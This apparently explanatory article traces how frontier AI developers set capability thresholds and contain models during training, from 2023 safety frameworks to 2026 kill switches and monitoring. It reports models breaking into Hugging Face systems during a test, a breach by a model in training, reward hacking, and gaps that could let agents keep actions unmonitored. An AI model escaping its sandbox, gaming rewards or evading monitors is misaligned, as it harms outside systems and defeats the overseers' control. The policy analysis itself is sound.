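# Containing AI models that cross capability thresholds during training

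## What capability thresholds and containment are

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which an AI developer's own rules require it to have stronger safeguards in place or stop work on the model. Containment means limiting what a model can reach or affect, and being able to detect a breach of those limits and stop the model. Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models have linked thresholds to containment in public documents, usually called safety frameworks. By 2026, models were reaching these thresholds during training.

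A model that can attack computers can be dangerous before it is released, because its developers connect it to computers to train it. Most other products become dangerous, if at all, when customers use them.

### How an unfinished model comes to act

Developers train a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the numbers that make it up. A pretrained model has absorbed a great deal but does little except continue text. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains it to complete tasks. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A frontier RL run repeats this with many copies of the model and a very large number of tasks. The model changes throughout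 the run, and engineers save versions of it, called checkpoints.

Many of the tasks are practical, such as writing software or looking things up, and a model needs tools to learn them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives its models browsers, computer-use tools and code environments, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A model in an RL run therefore issues commands that machines carry out, before its training to stay within its instructions is complete. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its internal models may still be going through alignment (the work of making a system behave as intended) and that researchers deliberately put them under adverse conditions.

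The scoring used in training can also create a hazard called reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to earn high rewards without achieving the intended outcome. If getting around a restriction raises the score and nothing in the scoring penalizes it, training will tend to strengthen that behavior.

### What a threshold measures

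METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of the policies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Developers normally base a threshold on a threat model, which is a plausible path from some ability to a catastrophe. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer identifies the ability that would make the path possible, then looks for tests that would show whether a model has that ability.

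OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs robust safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, including training, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

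A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find security flaws of every severity that the software's makers don't know about ("zero-days", since the makers have had no days to fix them) and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected real-world systems, without human guidance. The second is to devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from beginning to end, given only a broad goal. OpenAI first judged that a model had met this definition on September 1, 2026, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026).

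Neither half of the definition contains a number to specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" system must be. Test scores are considered, but OpenAI's framework bases the finding on what it calls holistic judgment of all the available evidence. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

A capability threshold is different from a compute threshold, which is a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. Lawmakers like to use such counts to decide which models a rule covers. A developer can calculate the count before training begins, and it leaves little room for argument. But it is only a proxy for what the model can do. OpenAI observed in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities without as much training as earlier methods needed. Two models with the same count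 may therefore differ widely in what they can do to a computer network.

A judgment of risk considers the model's ability, whether it is inclined to do the harmful thing, and the safeguards around it. Compute helps determine capability, which is only one part of risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, has developers define tiers of risk by capability and lets them add a model's propensities and estimates of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition covers the development and storage of a model as well as its use.

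A model that crosses a capability threshold can still pose little risk if the safeguards are good enough. The case for continuing work on it after it crosses the threshold therefore depends entirely on those safeguards.

### Two routes to harm

Safeguards have to guard against both people who misuse the model and the model's own actions. In OpenAI's account of a Critical cyber model, malicious actors may use the model to build attacks, or the model may take unauthorized actions without any malicious person involved. Theft belongs with misuse because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the refusals and monitoring that the developer added. Eleven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison have commitments on protecting the weights.

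A developer can decline to release a model that crosses the threshold, but this addresses only part of the danger from people. Although outside customers cannot misuse an unreleased model, a thief or disloyal employee might still obtain its weights from the company's machines. The company's staff may also use the model every day, which is called internal deployment. OpenAI's employees can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

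A ban on release does not stop a model from acting without authority during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during an internal test. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* notes that the models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had meant them to stay in a closed testing area. No customer was involved, so a ban on release would not have prevented the break-in.

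### Limiting, noticing, stopping

In August 2026, OpenAI said its approach rests on monitoring, alignment and security. If alignment works, the model does not try to do harm. Containment is for the case where it does try, and during training, that case needs the most attention. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain.

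Limiting access starts with a sandbox, an isolated software environment where a model can run code without reaching anything outside. OpenAI puts its sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers that keep the work separate from the physical machine) and cuts the whole cluster off from the live internet, so models practice browsing on a stored copy of web material. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also encrypts model weights to guard against theft. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI now requires the limits to hold even when an agent (a model working through a task with tools) makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to breach them.

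Developers cannot isolate a model completely, however, because engineers need connections to run and monitor experiments. Business Standard reports that after the July incident OpenAI reduced the links through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. A capable model might find a way to use any remaining link, so developers also need to know when the limits have failed.

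Monitoring is meant to detect breaches. In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to other models, which examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use. People review the cases that look serious. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which may help to explain why coverage was once narrower. By its own account, the company did not monitor every training run in which models used tools before the summer of 2026. By the autumn it was monitoring all frontier RL runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even full coverage depends on monitorability, which is how reliably an overseer can detect unsafe behavior from a model's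 reasoning and actions. For example, cheating is easier to catch when the model writes out its intention to cheat.

An alarm does not stop a training run by itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors flagged a breach by a model in training within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours afterwards.

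In response, OpenAI announced a central system called Control Room that November. Every research job needs its permission to get output from a model, and the output stops within 35 seconds of someone revoking that permission. If Control Room fails, all requests fail too, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Jobs in which models act as agents also need an approved safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

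CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds are counted only from the decision to stop. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, teams had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the work. Under those targets, a model could keep running for an hour after the monitors first flagged a concern, and the switch would account for about one percent of the delay.

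### What "reliable" would require

A developer that calls its containment reliable is claiming that it will notice in time when a model crosses a threshold, that the safeguards will be ready, that they will hold for the whole training run, and that someone outside the company can check.

Tests must produce results earlier for a Critical model than for any other, because the rule for Critical models applies during development and a result after the training run is too late. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for automated tests before deployment, and for a test of some checkpoint during development if the company's forecasts suggest severe risk at that stage. Identifying a Critical model in time therefore depends heavily on the forecast. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation), and OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt as a "lower bound" on what the model can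 do.

A developer that starts designing safeguards only after tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold must either stop and wait or carry on without them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, with models approaching or reaching the Critical level, the company was still rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the level of assurance that would suffice for the misuse safeguards is very unclear.

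We suspect that holding over the whole run is the hardest of the four, because small risks accumulate over many attempts. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt at a task ends in a breach, and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million, the chance of at least one breach in a million attempts is about 63 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent requires a *p* of about one in a hundred million, which testing can hardly establish. If ten thousand trials produce no breach, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about three in ten thousand. A rate just under that would produce an average of about 300 breaches in a million attempts.

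Unlike in the formula, the chance of a breach in a real run changes during training, and it may rise. The model at the end is more capable than the one the testers tried to contain at the start, and if a breach happens to raise the model's score, training makes another breach more likely.

A developer's assurances are weak evidence when it has a product to release. The 2025 framework provides for independent evaluation of a model's capabilities only if OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In a 2026 pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits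 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

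## The first promises to stop at a threshold, 2023 and 2024

The first safety framework appeared on September 19, 2023, when Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, then called ARC Evals, had come up with the idea and advised the company. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the general idea, which is that a developer specifies how much capability it can handle safely with its current protections.

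In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic described each of its levels as an if-then rule: if a system has certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place.

METR used biological weapons as an example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would have to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and that nobody could steal the weights. A developer that could not prevent misuse would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop developing such models until its security was good enough.

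The idea appealed partly because people who disagreed about the danger could accept the same rule. Someone who wanted a moratorium on AI development would get a stop if tests found dangerous capabilities, and someone who thought it too early to worry would lose nothing if the tests found none. *The current state of RSPs*, a summary from about a year later, likewise says that people may agree on how to respond to a warning sign while disagreeing about when it will appear. Another early defense, *RSPs are pauses done right*, presented the idea as more concrete than the general calls for a pause at the time.

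METR added the condition that the tests be accurate enough. It also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and did not intend them to replace regulation.

### What counted as dangerous

Anthropic modeled its scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, then its current model, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible. It would also reach that level if it showed early signs of an ability to replicate itself without human help.

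A model met Anthropic's threshold for self-replication if it passed half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task. Anthropic had no numerical threshold for misuse, and its tests for biological weapons were still in development.

Anthropic also counted any ability that further work could bring out of the model for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. Anyone with the weights could almost certainly train away the model's refusals for less than that, so teaching the model to refuse would not keep it below the threshold. The ASL-3 standard applied if the model was dangerous at any stage of its training.

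OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. According to *Scaling AI Safely*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, the framework used new terms but had a similar structure to METR's outline. OpenAI rated models before and after safeguards as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

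One way for a model to reach Critical for cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. Taken literally, that is a very high bar, and OpenAI lowered it in 2025 by requiring such exploits only in many well-protected systems. The other way, devising and carrying out a new attack strategy, stayed essentially the same.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, used threat models to define "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. It listed seven across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One cybersecurity level required only that a model be able to fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with limited security. A model might therefore cross Google DeepMind's threshold while OpenAI still rated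 it Medium, because the companies had no common standard for capability thresholds.

### The safety buffer

A model in training keeps improving between tests, so a test that triggers exactly at the dangerous level may trigger too late. To prevent this, the developer adds a safety buffer by setting the test to trigger at a lower level. The gap must be at least as large as the improvement the developer expects before the next test.

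Anthropic measured growth in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train the same model without any improvement in training methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, including during a training run, and also every three months, to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that just avoided triggering the test would need six times its current effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Since the next test would come at four times, the model could grow by another factor of 1.5 while the testers worked.

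Google DeepMind's plan had no such margin. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It would choose early warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly failed one test could therefore be at the dangerous level by the time the next one began, and the plan made no allowance for the time the test took.

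OpenAI planned to test more often, whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It relied on forecasts rather than a numerical buffer, and its restrictions applied if a model reached a risk level or if the company forecast that it would.

The same arithmetic works with time in place of compute. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and tests come every *t* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) between tests, and the buffer must be at least that large.

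If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 1.68-fold (2^0.75) in three months and 2.83-fold (2^1.5) in six. A developer that considers a horizon of ten hours dangerous and tests every three months should therefore set the test to trip at 10 ÷ 1.68, or just under six hours. A model with a horizon of 5.9 hours would not trip the test, but three months later its horizon would be 9.9 hours and it would trip the next one. If the developer instead waited six months and kept the same buffer, the model's horizon would reach 16.7 hours before the next test. Testing every six months would require a test that trips at about three and a half hours.

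The example's assumptions favor the developer. It treats the test as instantaneous, but if training continues for a month while staff run the test and decide what to do, four months pass between one result and the next. The horizon doubles in that time, and the 5.9-hour model reaches 11.8 hours. The example also assumes that the test reveals everything the model can do and that danger rises with the time horizon. Some thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical, have no numerical scale, so it is hard to say what a test set at 60 percent of the dangerous level would be.

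Above all, the example assumes smooth growth. If a new training method adds one extra doubling in a single quarter, the 5.9-hour model reaches almost 20 hours by the next test. The developer can't fix this by calculating more carefully, because it bases the buffer on past growth and the jump departs from that growth. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach was that the company might fail to anticipate what was coming exactly when progress was discontinuous.

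Effective compute had another weakness as a measure of growth. Anthropic proposed to track it by, for example, how well a model predicts a test set of text. RL could plausibly make a model much better at long tasks without changing that figure much, and then only the three-month rule would prompt a new test. Anthropic did warn that performance might not rise in step with compute midway through training, and it expected to revise its procedures as it learned more.

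### What was to happen to training

Anthropic gave the most detailed instructions. If a model crossed a test's threshold and the containment measures for the next level were ready, the company would activate them and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and assess how dangerous the model was. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and amend the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.

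Anthropic also planned what to do if a model had already passed the dangerous level during training. Staff would immediately lock down access to the model's weights, and senior people, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would decide whether to delete the weights. The company promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

OpenAI would continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was High or below. A model with Critical abilities could therefore stay in training if safeguards lowered its rating enough. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to, but it did not specify what evidence would be enough. Work to make the model safer could continue in any case. The company regarded a pause as a last resort. The chief executive, or someone he designated, would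 decide by default, and the board could reverse the decision.

To show how this would work, OpenAI described a hypothetical case, nearly three years before it judged a real model Critical for cybersecurity. Staff discover a much better prompting technique and now forecast that a model will be Critical for cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. Because of this forecast, months before any test result, the company stops training until it has safeguards that keep the risk at High or below and security against everyone who would now want to steal the model. Outside auditors confirm that the safeguards are sufficient before the work that would take the model to Critical begins.

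Google DeepMind made a weaker promise. If a model triggered the early warning tests before the right safeguards were ready, the company would put further development or deployment on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests. It could therefore respond to a warning by running more precise tests and continuing to train. More precise tests can be a reasonable response when the first ones are crude, but because the company could choose them instead of a pause, it hadn't committed to pausing.

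All of these promises faced the problem that if only cautious developers stop, incautious ones take the lead. METR suggested an exception for a developer that considered the risk from others' continued work unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception was narrower. The company could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development, but only in consultation with governments. The fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk would not in itself make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

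### Containment as protection from theft

The word "containment" was already in use in 2023, but with a narrower meaning than today. Anthropic distinguished deployment risks, which come from using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Its two examples of containment risks were a thief using a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping on its own during internal use.

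The containment measures for ASL-3 were mainly meant to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic promised security that would make theft unlikely for criminals and terrorist groups, and expensive for states. It also promised to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to employees who needed it. Anthropic did not consider an ASL-3 model itself a threat to containment, because it thought such a model would be unlikely to get past even simple security measures or to survive for long in the outside world.

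Google DeepMind defined five levels of security for model weights, numbered 0 to 4, and four levels of deployment safeguards. At security level 4, people would generally have no access to the weights, even when acting together. A missing security measure could delay training, while a missing deployment safeguard would delay only release. The announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), said the mitigations focused primarily on preventing theft of the model and misuse of its abilities. Google DeepMind left protection against a model that acted against people's interests to future versions of the framework.

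OpenAI also defined containment measures as those that reduce the risks of possessing a model, and its main examples were tighter access and stronger security. But it recognized that a model might break out itself. A model counted as Critical for autonomy if it could copy its own weights out of the company under the security in place at the time, and one of OpenAI's sample tests was whether a model could get through any important layer of defense around its weights.

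Anthropic came closest to the later meaning in a passage on deployment. For ASL-3 models, it promised to log everything the model produced in internal use, including during RL training, and to keep the logs for at least 30 days. Staff would monitor the logs for harmful use and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". The promise covered noticing such attempts and responding promptly, but it did not limit what a model in training could access or set a deadline for stopping the run. OpenAI did not monitor all its frontier RL runs until 2026.

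### Sixteen companies in Seoul

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the same promises. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company that had not yet published a safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

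The commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Companies would keep developing and deploying a model only if they judged the remaining risk to be below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation could bring the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

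This put a promise to stop development into an agreement that two governments had secured, but it left nearly everything else to the companies. They chose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and could define them by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which they used the model. They agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, so a company that tested only finished models could argue that it had kept its word. The agreement set no testing interval or safety buffer.

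Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but thought regulation would have to accompany them. When the summit closed, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*.

By December 2025, four more companies had signed, but six of the sixteen original signatories were missing from METR's list of companies with published frameworks: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

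### First drafts

Critics objected first to the name. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* argued that the phrase "responsible scaling" assumes that a company can scale responsibly and should keep scaling by default. It also accused supporters of conflating Anthropic's actual policy with an ideal one that nobody had written.

A more practical complaint was that the documents were underspecified. OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative, and its sample scorecard used X and Y as placeholders for test results. Google DeepMind had security levels and capability levels but had not yet decided which security level went with which capability. One critique was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, although it promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model. *Responsible Scaling*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and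 Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggested numbers. For example, a company might set its ASL-4 threshold at an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 before safeguards, and its ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower.

Early readers of OpenAI's beta also noticed that its limits on deployment seemed to cover only external release. OpenAI's definition of deployment supports this reading, because it refers to ways of releasing a technology "for external impact". The ban on deploying a model still rated High after safeguards would therefore not stop employees from using it. OpenAI did require tighter security for such a model and said this might include running it only in restricted environments. Anthropic's deployment measures explicitly covered internal use, so OpenAI could have avoided this gap even in 2023.

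The companies defended these policies as first drafts. OpenAI labeled its framework a beta and a "living document", and Dragan and colleagues called Google DeepMind's exploratory. Anthropic thought it would almost certainly need to iterate rapidly and correct course, and it revised its policy in October 2024. Calling them drafts is a good answer to the complaint about missing numbers, because nobody in 2023 knew how to measure most of these abilities, and a precise threshold in the wrong place could have been worse than a vague one.

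Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each change their frameworks without the agreement of anyone outside the company, so their procedures for making changes were a weak safeguard against relaxing a rule just as it became burdensome. Anthropic required its board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, and promised to publish changes before they took effect. OpenAI's leadership would decide on changes, and its board could reverse them. Google DeepMind said only that it would review its framework periodically and publish substantive revisions.

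## How the rules changed near the thresholds, 2025 to mid-2026

Anthropic began to loosen its rules after a year of trying to follow them. In October 2024, it reported that it had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the promised sixfold buffer. It judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led staff to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of future progress because it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

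Both explanations are plausible, but the changes doubled the time between tests and removed the fixed margin that covered it.

In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. It argued that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

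### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. It removed the Low and Medium ratings, which it had not used in its practical work, and kept High and Critical. It also cut the list of dangers with thresholds to three categories, dropping persuasion from the framework and moving nuclear threats and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research.

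| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Turns unknown flaws into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a broad goal |
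| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. It therefore cannot classify its own model as below the threshold just because a rival's model already gives the same help.

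A decision begins with automated tests, and for each one OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts. If the group decides it has, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each and the evidence that they work. The group then recommends whether to deploy the model, test the safeguards further or strengthen them.

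The recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions, but only the board itself can overrule the people who are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

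OpenAI gave several pages of example safeguards for High models, including sandboxes, limits on internet access, human approval of a model's actions, and tests of whether a model can get past a deliberately weakened version of the company's controls. It gave no examples for Critical models. In all three categories, it instructed that the company "halt further development" of these models until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

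The framework is most naturally read as requiring OpenAI to both write the standard and meet it before work resumes. The instruction to specify a standard would, on its own, let work resume once the standard was written, but the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk while a Critical model is in development. The weakness was that OpenAI might have to write the standard while an expensive training run was paused, which is a bad time to decide how much safety is enough. The company expected to avoid this by updating the framework before any model reached Critical.

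OpenAI's 2025 rule keeps the 2023 idea that a forecast can trigger action, by also requiring extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. The 2023 example included outside auditors, but the 2025 rule has no equivalent.

The second version partly closed the gap that readers had found in the beta's treatment of internal use. A model that is High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale. The company did not define "large-scale". It also described the danger as arising when such a model can also carry out long tasks without direction, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a High model that can't. In biology, a High model needs misuse safeguards only before external release.

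### If a rival goes first

OpenAI also added a clause for cases where it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that category, as long as it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

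The clause requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the least careful developer, so it requires very little if that developer has almost none. The condition about overall risk offers some protection, although OpenAI itself assesses whether it meets that condition.

The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for containment. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's model, refusing them the same help from OpenAI's prevents less harm. But a rival's badly contained model doesn't make OpenAI's less likely to break out of a training run, and if both are poorly contained, there are two chances of a breach. The clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and containment, and it covers Critical systems, whose safeguards apply during training.

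Anthropic had widened its own exception six months earlier. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Anthropic would consider looser rules only in an extreme emergency under the 2023 version of its policy. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In that case, Anthropic would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. By the spring of 2025, both companies' promises therefore depended on what their competitors did, and neither company had yet declared that a model might have crossed a major threshold.

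### Acting on suspicion

Anthropic acted first, activating its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping people build chemical or biological weapons. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use other tools on a user's behalf, as High capability in biology. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High capability in cybersecurity. All three decisions were precautions, and neither company claimed to have shown that its models could do what the thresholds described.

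OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains the general practice without naming the models. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company is "unable to rule out" that it has, even without direct evidence. The rule follows from the limits of simple tests, which can rule out a dangerous ability but cannot establish one. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work is very unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, but a model that can answer them may still fail at the practical steps.

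By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

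Safeguards can be worth their cost even when a company only suspects that a model has crossed a threshold. Let *q* be the chance that it has, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the average loss they would prevent if it has. Acting costs *C* and not acting costs *qL* on average, so the safeguards are worth having if *q* is greater than *C*/*L*. If they cost $50 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss, they are worth having when the chance is above 1 percent. If preventing the same loss required a halt in development that cost $4 billion, the chance would have to be above 80 percent.

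These figures are only illustrative, and the possible loss is probably greater at a higher threshold. But they may help explain why developers found it easier to be cautious at ASL-3 and High than at the levels above. They don't reflect that the company bears most of the cost of safeguards, while the public would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore wait for more certainty before applying safeguards than the public would want.

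If a developer activates safeguards unnecessarily, filters block some legitimate customers and staff neglect other work. Karnofsky is unsure whether Anthropic's protection against misuse of its models in this area was worth the effort. He also worries that the focus on preventing theft of the weights displaced ordinary security improvements. Activating safeguards as a precaution also does little to warn others, because a company that admits it doesn't know whether its model is dangerous can hardly persuade governments or competitors to respond as if it were.

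If the developer wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, the model is released with weaker protections against the people whose misuse the threshold was meant to address. For GPT-5.3-Codex, such a mistake could also have affected OpenAI's own systems, because the High rating in cybersecurity triggered the extra rule on internal use.

Activating the standard did lead Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes the weights harder to steal. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. But on May 14, the same month it activated the security standard, Anthropic also narrowed it by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders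 working for a state. Anthropic argued that for biological weapons the main danger was many users getting around the model's protections, and that theft was less likely to cause this.

This was a reasonable argument about biological weapons. But safeguards against misuse and theft do little to limit what a model can access during training, so the activation did not test containment in that sense.

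### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was below the next threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

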